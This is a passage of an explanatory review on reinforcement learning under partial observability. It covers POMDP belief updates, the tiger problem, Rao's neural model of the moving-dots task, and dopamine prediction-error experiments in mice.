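# How brains build internal models from ambiguous sensory sequences: reinforcement learning under partial observability

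## Hidden states, beliefs and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal, a robot or a computer program, can learn from rewards which actions to take. The basic theory assumes that the agent perceives everything about its situation that affects what happens next. Animals rarely do, because most of what matters to them is out of sight or hard to identify. They have to infer it from a sequence of ambiguous clues while still learning how to respond. Researchers call this reinforcement learning under partial observability. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, consider it the natural way to pose a basic question in neuroscience, which is how the brain builds an internal model of the world and uses it to guide action.

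*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog that has learned to expect a walk when its owner picks up the leash. The owner then starts keeping the car keys under the leash, so a hand on the leash can now mean that the owner is about to go for a walk or about to drive off. Which of these is true is the hidden state, and the sight of the hand on the leash is the observation. The observation's value to the dog depends on what came before it, such as whether the owner was just looking for the keys.

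### The formal problem

The standard formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for the field of artificial intelligence. Time runs in steps, and a POMDP has these parts:

- a set of states s, the possible true conditions of the world;
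- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations o, with probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of sensing o after action a has led to s′;
- rewards R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward k steps away by γ multiplied by itself k times.

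"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that knew the state could ignore the past. Here the agent does not know the state, and its observations lack the Markov property, so its past observations and actions matter too. It must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most discounted reward on average.

In a building with many similar corridors, a robot whose policy assigns an action to each observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". An agent can instead remember what it has sensed and done, but a complete record grows without limit, so it needs a summary.

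The belief is such a summary. It assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state, given all that the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state by carrying the old probabilities forward through the transitions. The factor in front of it corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the new observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

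Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a row of four squares. The third is a goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in squares one, two and four. When it moves east, the prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent doesn't see the goal, so it rules out square three and rescales the rest to get 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.74 to square four, even though every square it has observed looked the same.

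Given the belief, no further detail of the past improves the agent's estimate of the state or its choice of action. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. The POMDP can therefore be treated as a fully observed decision process, the belief MDP, in which the belief replaces the state. The actions stay the same, and the reward for action a is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief. Transitions run from belief to belief, and only the observation is random, because the update formula determines the next belief once the observation arrives. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

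Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, oddly, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. The construction is sound only because the agent computes its beliefs from correct transition and observation probabilities. An agent with a wrong internal model can carry out every step above correctly and still act badly.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues, and researchers still use it to test trained agents. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The tiger stays in place when the agent listens, but opening either door starts a new round with the tiger placed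 at random.

At first the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening a door would lose 45 on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The tiger has not moved, so only the correction step matters: 0.5 × 0.85 for the left against 0.5 × 0.15 for the right, which gives a belief of 0.85 in the left. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected payoff of

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

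An agent that acted on the most probable state would open the door here. It would be right 85% of the time but lose heavily over the long run, so a best guess cannot replace the belief.

If the next sound also comes from the left, the weights become 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief in the left rises to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97. The expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is then about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the two sounds cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

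An agent with a belief of 0.85 and two moves left does better to listen for a second sound than to open a door at once, which loses 6.5 on average. Listening has a reward of −1. With probability 0.745, the second sound agrees with the first, and the agent then opens a door for an expected reward of 6.7. With probability 0.255, the sounds disagree, and the best last move is to listen again, for another −1. The expected total is about +3.7, so listening first improves the agent's prospects by about ten points, even though it earns nothing itself and doesn't change the world.

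The gain comes entirely from the agent's ability to act on what it hears. If it had to open the right-hand door regardless, the good and bad cases would again average −6.5, minus the penalty for listening. Information has value when it can change what the agent does. The POMDP needs no separate mechanism to account for this value, because it treats listening as another action and evaluates it by the same sum of expected rewards.

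Kaelbling and colleagues found that when the game repeats endlessly and the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard it two more times on one side than on the other. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the expected reward for opening a door to 9.4, but the extra listening delays the next round. Over many rounds, the reward averages about 1.08 per move with a lead of two and about 0.98 with a lead of three. If each sound is only 65% reliable, the agent must wait for a lead of five, so it needs more memory.

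### Learning values from prediction errors

In the tiger problem the agent has the probabilities and payoffs from the start. An animal has to learn what its situation is worth. The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from there on:

V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Temporal difference (TD) learning starts from a rough estimate of value, written V̂, and improves it at every step. It uses the reward prediction error:

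δₜ = rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

The error δ is the reward just received, plus the discounted new estimate of value, minus the old estimate. If the outcome is better than the old estimate implied, δ is positive and the old estimate rises by a small fraction of δ, set by the learning rate. Say an agent values its present state at 0.4, receives nothing, and arrives in a state it values at 0.8. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old estimate to 0.432. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from rewards to the events that reliably precede them. The brief bursts and pauses of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resemble this error signal, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took up the theory.

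TD learning relies on the Markov property, which is lost when an agent treats its raw observations as states. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan analyzed the consequences in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In one of their examples, two distinguishable places each lead, without reward, to a spot that looks the same either way. At the next step, the agent receives a reward of 2 if it came from the first place and nothing if it came from the second. If it arrives by each route half the time, TD learning estimates the value of the shared spot as 1 (leaving later rewards aside). It then assigns the same value to both earlier places, although their true values are 2 and 0. More experience does not correct this error, because each one-step update for those places uses the estimated value of the ambiguous spot, not the reward that follows it.

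Responding only to the current observation can make behaviour arbitrarily worse. Singh and colleagues describe two states that look identical, with two actions. The first action gives a reward of R in one state and moves the agent to the other, where the same action gives −R and leaves the agent in place. The second action does the same with the states swapped. An agent that always chooses the same action receives R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing at random breaks even on average. An agent that alternates between the actions, which requires one bit of memory, loses R at most once and then gains R at every step.

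The remedy is to learn values for a summary of the past instead of the latest observation. Hennig and colleagues estimate value as a weighted sum of features, V̂ₜ = w · zₜ, where z is the summary and w is a list of weights. TD learning changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error and to how active its feature was. If the features are beliefs, an unexpected reward changes the value of every state the agent might have been in, with the largest change for the state it thought most likely.

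For one class of tasks this simple weighted sum is exactly right. In Pavlovian conditioning, where an animal receives cues and rewards whatever it does, each hidden state k has a fixed value V(k), and the value of a belief is the average

V(b) = Σₖ b(k) V(k)

When an animal has no choice of action, its beliefs don't affect what happens, so the value of an uncertain belief is the average of the values of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. This no longer holds when the animal can choose. With one move left in the tiger problem, knowing that the tiger is on the left is worth 10, and so is knowing that it is on the right. A belief of 0.5 in each is worth −1 rather than the average of 10, because the agent doesn't know which door is safe and does best to listen.

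### Why exact planning fails

Even with a good internal model, a brain or a machine cannot easily solve the belief MDP, because beliefs form a continuum and the agent needs an action for every point on it. If the agent fixes a complete plan in advance, such as "listen; if the sound comes from the left, do this, otherwise that", the plan's value is an average over states, weighted by the belief, and is therefore a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best achievable value is the upper edge of all these lines. Lambrechts credits the proof to Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). The edge sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and rises towards certainty.

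A planner can therefore compare a finite number of plans, but that number grows rapidly with each added move. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3 plans for one move, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most are useless (only 5 of the 27 two-move plans are ever best), and some algorithms avoid listing them all. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Better programming will not remove the difficulty in general. According to Sutton and Barto's course slides, *Partial Observability*, planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in general. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. Approximate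 methods can handle considerably larger problems, but Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, describe optimal planning over beliefs as intractable for all but the simplest tasks.

### Three ways to join inference and learning

If brains do not plan exactly, they may still infer hidden states and learn values by trial and error. There are three main proposals for how the two fit together, and they share more than their vocabularies suggest. The belief update has the form

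new belief = f(old belief, last action, new observation)

A recurrent network is a neural network whose activity depends on its own previous activity as well as on its current input. It has the form

new activity = f(old activity, last action, new observation)

As Hennig and colleagues point out, these are the same equation. The proposals differ over where the function f comes from. In the belief update, f follows from the internal model and Bayes' rule, whereas in a network it depends on the connection strengths, which training can change.

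One approach is to compute beliefs from a known model and then learn values based on those beliefs. Kwon and colleagues build agents like this for a task with continuous movement. A standard tracking algorithm, the extended Kalman filter, maintains an approximate belief about the state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions to take given that belief. The same beliefs can serve every goal in an environment. An animal that knows where it probably is can use that knowledge to find water today and food tomorrow. However, a designer, evolution or earlier learning has to supply the model. Singh and colleagues objected in the 1990s that such methods usually assume that even the number of hidden states is known, and that whatever the agent learns about acting is wasted until its state estimates become good enough to use. Hennig and colleagues add that the size of the belief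 grows with the number of states, including those that have no bearing on reward.

In another proposal, a recurrent network learns its memory from reward, without a model of the environment. The reward prediction error adjusts the value weights and, through backpropagation through time, the recurrent connections that produce the features. Training requires no information about what the hidden states are or whether there are any. The learned memory can be much smaller than the full belief because it has to preserve only the differences between histories that change the expected reward. However, reward provides little information for learning a memory, because it is a single number at each step and is often zero.

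Observations are more plentiful than rewards. In the remaining proposal, the network learns its memory by predicting what it will sense next, and the agent learns values or actions from that memory. Lambrechts traces the idea of a memory made of predictions to 2001, the same year that recurrent networks for learning values from reward appeared. Kuo and colleagues train two separate networks. One learns to predict the coming observations and rewards, and the other learns from reward how to act on the first network's summary. The second network's learning signal never alters the first. They argue that agents that learn memory and policy together from reward alone can end up with a poor memory. However, a network trained to predict may learn details of the scene that never affect reward.

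The tiger problem shows why these arrangements are hard to tell apart from the outside. An agent can follow the best policy without using probabilities, by keeping a running count of sounds on the left minus sounds on the right and opening a door when the count reaches two in either direction. Kaelbling and colleagues derived such a counter from the belief solution. Each value of the count corresponds to one belief. A lead of one for either side corresponds to a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is there, and a lead of two corresponds to 0.97. An experimenter who recorded the count could therefore read the belief from it perfectly, even though the counter contains no model of tigers and never applies Bayes' rule.

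## Judging a noisy motion display: an early neural model built on a POMDP

Neuroscientists have long studied a task with nearly the same structure as the tiger problem. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move in random directions. The fraction that move together is called the coherence. The monkey reports their direction by moving its eyes to a target on that side, and it gets a reward if it is correct. In the reaction-time version, which Roitman and Shadlen used in 2002, the monkey answers whenever it is ready. It can tell the direction almost at once when coherence is high, but a brief look gives it very little information when coherence is low, so it has to decide how long to keep looking as well as which direction to report.

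### The task as a POMDP

Rao (2010), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, modeled this task as a POMDP and proposed how networks of neurons could learn to solve it. The hidden state is the direction of motion and, in the fuller version of the model, also the coherence. Both stay fixed until the monkey answers. At each time step the agent can look for one more step, choose left or choose right. The reward is −1 for looking, +20 for a correct choice and −400 for a wrong one. The large penalty represents the time-out that monkeys get after an error.

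Rao simplified each moment of viewing to one of two observations, "leftward" or "rightward". The probability that an observation matches the true direction increases from 0.5 at zero coherence to 1 at full coherence. If this increase is linear, an observation at 40% coherence is right 70% of the time. After three more leftward observations than rightward ones, the agent's belief in leftward motion is 0.93. At 8% coherence, each observation is right only 54% of the time, so the agent needs 14 more observations in one direction than the other to reach a belief of 0.9.

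### How Rao's model learns when to stop

The first of the model's three parts computes the belief. Bayes' rule involves multiplication, whereas simple model neurons add their inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a recurrent network could in principle compute the belief. Rao assigned this computation to the cortex, with area MT, a visual area that responds to motion, supplying the evidence. In the simulations, however, he calculated the beliefs directly from the formula, using the correct probabilities. The model therefore shows how an agent could learn to use beliefs, but not how it could acquire the internal model needed to compute them, which Rao left as an open problem.

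The second part learns values. The belief b feeds a layer of units (11 in the first simulations), and each unit i responds most strongly to its own preferred belief bᵢ*:

gᵢ(b) = exp(−‖b − bᵢ*‖² ÷ σ²)

Here σ² sets how broadly the unit responds. The estimated value is a weighted sum of the units' activities, and TD learning adjusts the weights. The preferred beliefs also shift slowly, which spreads the units over the beliefs that matter for predicting reward.

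The third part chooses among three actions: "look", "left" and "right". It uses the same layer, with a separate set of weights leading to each action, and picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted input. The same prediction error trains these weights. If an action leads to a better outcome than expected, the agent becomes more likely to take it when it next holds a similar belief.

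Rao placed the second and third parts in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The striatum, their input stage, would hold the layer of preferred beliefs, and dopamine neurons would broadcast the prediction error.

At the start of training, every value is zero and the three actions are equally likely. An agent that chooses at a belief of 0.5 loses 190 points on average, so it soon stops choosing when it is unsure. Choices made near certainty usually earn the 20 points. Looking brings a small penalty but tends to lead to beliefs of higher value. After 6,000 trials, the agent mostly kept looking while its belief in rightward motion was between 0.2 and 0.8, and chose once its belief in either direction was about 0.9, a threshold Rao had not put into the model.

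The learned rule was not the best available, though. At 2% coherence, the agent looked for about 680 steps before a correct choice, which left it with 20 − 680 = −660 points. Guessing at once would have lost only 190 on average. The agent could not give up early on a nearly hopeless display because its value and action networks received only the belief about direction. In a later simulation, Rao hid the coherence and gave the networks a belief about that too, but the agent still used roughly the same threshold for easy displays (60% coherence) and hard ones (8%). Rao took this as a correct discovery that reward depends only on direction, but how useful another look is does depend on coherence, because a look at a hard display reveals less.

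### Comparison with monkeys

Rao compared the shapes of the model's curves with those of one monkey from Roitman and Shadlen's experiment, without trying to fit them closely. The model reached 82% correct at a coherence of 4.3%, and the monkey reached it at 6.8%. Both responded faster to stronger motion.

He also compared the model's belief units with neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex involved in eye movements. The average activity of 54 LIP neurons rose while the monkey watched, and rose faster for stronger motion, as the belief did. The model makes a sharper prediction about the starting point, because the initial belief in each direction falls from a half to a quarter when there are four possible directions instead of two. Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen had found in 2008 that, before the motion began, LIP neurons fired at slightly more than half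 the rate with four directions as with two.

The model's prediction errors partly matched dopamine activity. In 2010 recordings by Nomoto and colleagues, dopamine neurons responded more to easy displays than to hard ones, and more to the announcement of a reward after a hard display than after an easy one. The model's prediction errors showed the same pattern. But on hard trials the model also predicted a negative phase, which was not apparent in the neurons' responses on ordinary-reward trials.

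### Thresholds that fall with time

Rao's agent could also learn to decide with less certainty as time ran out. When he gave it a clock, a deadline of 20 steps and a penalty of 2,000 for missing it, its threshold fell almost to 0.5 near the end. Churchland and colleagues also reported a falling threshold in monkeys, although the ordinary reaction-time task has no such deadline.

Huang and Rao (2013), in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain*, derived one without assuming a deadline. They combined direction and coherence into one hidden quantity μ, the chance that the next spike from motion-sensitive neurons in MT comes from a neuron that prefers rightward motion. A μ above 0.5 means that the dots are moving right, and its distance from 0.5 reflects the coherence. If every μ is equally likely at first, then after m_R rightward and m_L leftward spikes the belief is

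b(μ) ∝ μ^m_R × (1 − μ)^m_L

The two counts therefore determine the entire belief. This makes the problem small enough to solve by dynamic programming, so Huang and Rao computed the best action for each pair of counts instead of training an agent. Early in a trial, the best action is always to keep looking. Later, the best action is to choose right even if the share of rightward spikes is only slightly above half.

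Two effects contribute to this fall. First, a small majority is stronger evidence in a large sample. If 3 out of 3 spikes are rightward, the probability of rightward motion is about 94%, and it is also about 94% if 58 out of 100 are. An agent that always required the same certainty would therefore accept a smaller share as the sample grew, even though the lead it required would rise from 3 spikes to 16. Second, the certainty worth waiting for falls over time. A display that is still unclear after long viewing is probably weak, and may contain no common motion at all, so the agent does better to answer than to keep watching. A falling curve for the share of spikes is not enough to show that the second effect is at work.

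The model closely matched the accuracy and response times of a monkey from Roitman and Shadlen's experiment when a correct choice earned 50 points, an error earned nothing and each observation carried a penalty of 0.1. Only one parameter shaped the accuracy curve. It was the ratio of the reward difference between correct and wrong choices to the penalty per observation, and it equaled 500 here. Two other parameters converted model steps into milliseconds. Huang and Rao then modeled a person whom Hanks and colleagues had tested at normal speed and again with instructions to respond more slowly. Raising the ratio from 450 to 1,250, with everything else fixed, accounted for the slower and more accurate answers.

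Huang and Rao assumed that LIP firing reflects the gap between the estimated share of rightward spikes and the current threshold. When there is no common motion, the share stays near a half, and the falling threshold alone makes the firing rise. This rise reached half its maximum after 123 milliseconds in the model and 133 in the recordings. The rate at which firing built up also increased with coherence by nearly the same amount in both (227.7 against 222.5 spikes per second squared for each unit of coherence). This second match is partly due to Huang and Rao taking the scale of the model's firing rates from the recordings.

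LIP neurons thus represent the belief in Rao's model, but the distance to a reward-dependent threshold in Huang and Rao's model. Both quantities rise during a trial and resemble the data, so rising activity is weak evidence that LIP represents a belief.

### Drift-diffusion models

The standard account of the dots task is a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence adds up over time until the total reaches one of two bounds, and the bound it reaches determines the choice. Such models fit accuracy and response times well without using beliefs or rewards.

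They are also closer to Rao's model than the vocabulary suggests. If the coherence is known and each observation is right with probability p, then

log(b ÷ (1 − b)) = (rightward observations − leftward observations) × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

where b is the belief in rightward motion. At a given coherence, a threshold on the belief is the same rule as a bound on the running total, just as an agent in the tiger problem can replace its belief with a count. Choices and response times cannot show which of the two a brain tracks. When the coherence varies unseen, the same total means different things at different times, and a diffusion model may need a bound that changes during the trial.

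Huang and Rao objected that researchers add such changes ad hoc. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a 2026 study of parietal cortex, still does this. Three of its model's seven parameters set the bound's starting height, when it begins to collapse and how fast. Fitting these parameters describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the bound has that shape, which a POMDP derives from the payoffs.

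The two approaches can also be combined. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) notes that fixed thresholds are optimal for the basic drift-diffusion model but not in general. It rewrites its own extended diffusion model as a POMDP to find the best policy. The diffusion model still describes how evidence accumulates, while the POMDP is used to work out when to stop.

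An experimenter could test whether reward sets the bound by changing the payoffs and checking whether the bound moves as far as the POMDP predicts, without refitting the model. Recent experiments support part of this idea. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025), people judging moving dots adjusted their stopping rule to the cost of time. They seemed to apply one criterion to all motion strengths, much like Rao's agent. According to the paper, this was sensible because so many of the displays were hard that judging the difficulty first would not have been worthwhile.

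*Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) reduces the guesswork about hidden evidence by showing the running total on the screen. A pigeon wanders between two piles of seed, and the participant stops it to predict which pile it would reach. The pigeon's position at that moment is a fairly direct measure of the participant's bound, and these bounds proved flexible.

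Behavior can be flexible without being optimal. In *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases*, monkeys' adjustments were consistent with following the slope of their own reward rate to a solution that was good enough. This seems closer to trial-and-error learning, as in Rao's model, than to Huang and Rao's exact solution. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) warns that fitting the wrong model can make behavior look as if it is adjusting when it is not, and extends the warning to perceptual tasks.

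Rao built his model so that one part computes a belief and another learns its value, but none of these experiments shows that the brain is divided this way. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents received simulated dot displays and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Their recurrent networks learned to make decisions similar to those of primates without being given a formula for the belief.

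### Active inference

A more radical alternative keeps the beliefs but drops the separate value function. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, argue that explanations based on value are circular because they define value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes, and optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value. In their theory, active inference, an agent has prior expectations about the states it will occupy and acts to make its observations fit them. A thirsty monkey would expect to get juice, and would look and choose in ways that fulfil that expectation.

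Value is then the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent's internal model assigns to its observations. If the model assigns one outcome ten times the probability of another, the first is worth about 2.3 units more. In practice the agent minimizes "free energy", a quantity it can calculate, which is never smaller than the surprise of its observations (the negative of that logarithm).

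Friston and colleagues show that prior expectations can reproduce any optimal policy. This makes the theory general, but a good fit to a monkey's choices could not then favour it over a reward-based POMDP. The charge of circularity can also be made against their theory, since a theorist who is free to choose the expectations can explain any policy after the fact. They reply that the expectations follow from a deeper drive to reduce uncertainty.

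That drive could be tested, because in Rao's model, and in Huang and Rao's, looking is worthwhile only if it can improve a later choice, whereas in current versions of active inference, agents also seek information for its own sake. *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference* (Parr, Demirel and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulates speakers and listeners who favour actions that bring either preferred or informative observations. In the test, a monkey could keep watching the dots, for a small penalty, after its answer and reward were already fixed. The two reward-based models predict that it would stop at once, whereas an agent drawn to information might go on watching until it was sure of the direction. Continued watching would count against those two models, but not against reward-based accounts in general, because a theorist could add a reward for information.

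## Waiting for a reward that may not come: dopamine and beliefs in mice

A monkey's answer about moving dots depends on both what it infers and how it decides to respond. Pavlovian conditioning removes the decision, because the animal gets a cue and then a reward whatever it does. This leaves the animal's expectation, which researchers can measure moment by moment through the activity of its dopamine neurons.

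Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) connected this activity to TD learning. In the experiments behind their proposal, monkeys received a cue and, about a second later, a reward. Early in training, the dopamine neurons fired a burst when the reward arrived. After training, the burst came at the cue, and the reward had much less effect. If the reward failed to come, the neurons paused when it was due.

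Reward prediction errors follow the same course. An unexpected cue makes value jump, which produces a positive error. Value stays high until the reward is due, then drops. This drop cancels most of the reward's effect on the error. If no reward comes, the drop produces a negative error.

The early models tracked timing with a clock that started at the cue, and they learned a separate value for each moment after it. Hollerman and Schultz found a problem with this in 1998, when they occasionally gave monkeys the reward half a second early. Dopamine neurons responded strongly to the early reward, as the theory predicts, but they did not pause at the usual time. The models predict a pause because the clock keeps running after an early reward, so value still drops at the usual time.

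One fix is to reset the clock whenever a reward arrives. In the book chapter *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, Starkweather and Uchida call this ad hoc because it doesn't cover other cases in which an animal has to infer its situation. For instance, if no reward comes, nothing resets the clock.

Daw, Courville and Touretzky (2006) proposed a more general solution in *Representation and timing in theories of the dopamine system*, having first set it out in a conference paper, *Timing and Partial Observability in the Dopamine System*. They divided the task into two hidden states, one in which a reward is coming and one in which the animal is between trials. How long each state lasts can vary, and the animal infers which one it is in from cues, rewards and elapsed time. It then computes the prediction error from the value of its belief. After an early reward, the animal infers that it is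 now between trials, so it expects no further reward and nothing causes a pause in dopamine firing.

As in Rao's model of the dots task, the animal learns the value of each state by trial and error. If it stopped being thirsty, it would have to experience the states again to learn their new values, because it could not work them out from its internal model.

### When one reward in ten is missing

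In the monkeys' task, a reward always followed the cue, so there was little to infer. In 2017, Starkweather, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman made mice uncertain by leaving out some of the rewards. They trained each mouse on one of two tasks, in which an odour was followed by a drop of water after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The delay varied in steps of 0.2 seconds and was most often near 2 seconds. The water always came in one task but on only 90% of trials in the other, where no cue distinguished the trials without water.

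This small difference reversed the pattern of dopamine activity. When the water was certain, later deliveries produced smaller responses, but when it was 90% likely, they produced larger ones.

The first pattern was familiar from earlier experiments with variable delays. When water is certain to come, a mouse has more reason to expect it as time passes. The chance that it will come at the next possible moment, given that it has not come yet, rises from about 5% at 1.2 seconds to 100% at 2.8 seconds. The longer the wait, the more this expectation cancels the dopamine response to the water.

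In the 90% task, waiting also tells the mouse something less welcome. Let F be the share of rewards that would already have arrived if this were a rewarded trial. By Bayes' rule, the belief that no reward is coming is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − F))

When the mouse smells the odour, F is 0 and its belief that no reward will come is 0.1. By the time half the rewards would have arrived, this belief rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18. By the time nine tenths would have arrived, it rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53, so the mouse should think that getting nothing is slightly more likely than getting a reward.

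The value at each moment is the belief that a reward is coming, multiplied by what a guaranteed reward would be worth at that moment. The errors below are calculated with a reward of 1 and the discount factor that Hennig and colleagues adopted from the mouse work, 0.93 per 0.2-second step. The calculation leaves out imprecise timing and the value of later trials.

| Reward arrives at | Belief just beforehand that it is coming (90% task) | Prediction error, 100% task | Prediction error, 90% task |
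|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 s | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 2.4 s | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 2.8 s | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In the 90% task, the error first shrinks a little because the reward is getting closer. Then the mouse begins to doubt that a reward is coming, so a late one is a considerable surprise.

The chance of a reward at the next moment would not explain this rise. Even with the omissions included, that chance increases from about 4% at 1.2 seconds to 34% at 2.6 seconds, and is still 30% at 2.8 seconds. If that chance alone determined how much the response was suppressed, late rewards would have produced smaller responses in both tasks.

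A long wait was not enough to produce the large response, even though animals time long intervals less precisely, which could make any late reward a bit unexpected. The experimenters also trained the mice on an odour whose reward, when it came, always came at 2.8 seconds. The neurons responded less to that reward than to one that arrived 2.8 seconds after the odour with the variable delay.

The reversal still does not prove that mice compute probabilities. Suppose a mouse has only a clock that starts at the odour and resets at the reward, and uses TD learning to attach a value to each reading. In the 90% task, late readings seldom lead to water, so the mouse will learn to give them low values. Each reading corresponds to exactly one belief, as each count does in the tiger problem, so the clock can completely replace the belief. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal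 cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, acknowledge that a model of this kind reproduces the 2017 recordings.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

Starkweather and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to prefer beliefs. They studied the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that other researchers had linked to timing. They used a virus to make neurons there produce an artificial receptor, so that an injected drug would temporarily quiet them. In test recordings, more than 60% of the neurons fell below half their normal firing rate. The main experiment used eight mice, four for each task. The mice received the drug or salt water on alternate recording days, while electrodes recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region.

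The drug made no difference in the 100% task, where later rewards still produced smaller responses. In the 90% task, the average response became flat instead of rising with waiting time.

The flat average hid a lot of variation between neurons. After salt water, 29 of 41 neurons responded more to later rewards, while after the drug, 24 of 47 responded less to them. Among neurons with a statistically significant trend, responses to later rewards rose in nine and fell in one after salt water, and rose in seven and fell in nine after the drug. So after the drug, many neurons in the 90% task behaved as they would in the 100% task. The shift in these counts is only just significant (p = 0.04), and it comes from four animals.

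A clock with learned values can't easily explain this shift, because the mouse would have to learn a new set of values to reverse the trend, and the recordings began only 15 minutes after the injection. On the belief account, the shift requires just that the mouse fail to update its belief towards "no reward". It then treats the reward as certain throughout the wait, and its prediction errors follow the 100% column of the table above.

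Starkweather and colleagues simulated this fault by fixing the belief at 100% and leaving the learned values unchanged. When 60% of the simulated runs had the fault, the average was flat and the individual runs varied much as the neurons had. They chose 60% to fit the data, but a figure like that is reasonable because the drug missed part of the region and they had treated only one side of the brain.

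They also simulated a damaged internal clock. This flattened the responses in the 100% task as well, and it abolished the pauses when a reward failed to come. Neither happened in the mice. When water failed to come after an odour with a fixed delay of 1.2 or 2.8 seconds, their dopamine neurons still paused at about the right time, so the drug seems to have affected inference but not timing.

In the 90% task, the fixed-delay odours also went unrewarded one time in ten. A belief stuck at 100% should raise the expected reward after these odours by a ninth, from 0.9 to 1, and so make the response to the water smaller. But the response did not differ significantly between drug and salt-water days, and was about 55% of the response to unexpected water. Starkweather and colleagues take this as evidence that the mice had not lost all sense of risk, which seems right. The result also counts slightly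 against their simulation, although the expected change may have been too small to detect. The drug did not alter the mice's licking, so the dopamine recordings are the only evidence for impaired inference.

### Two reward sizes and the sizes in between

Time plays a smaller part in the experiment by Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*. Eleven mice smelled the same odour on every trial and received sugar water two seconds after the odour began. Trials came in blocks of five, with a tone before each block. The rewards in a block were either all small (1 microlitre) or all big (10 microlitres). The tone and the odour were the same for both, so the mouse could tell which kind of block it was in only when it tasted the first reward.

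After training the mice for more than 20 days, the experimenters added rare blocks with rewards of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres. Over the whole study, each mouse had about 3,980 trials with each of the two familiar sizes and about 42 with each new one. The experimenters wanted to know what a mouse would expect on the second trial of a new block, after receiving the unfamiliar amount once.

An ordinary TD learner treats the odour as one state with one value. If that value is 5.5 microlitres, the average of the two familiar sizes, the error for a reward r on the first trial is r − 5.5. The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards r. With a learning rate α, the error on the second trial is

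(1 − α) × (r − 5.5)

This is still a straight line, only less steep. Whatever the learning rate, a bigger reward produces a bigger error.

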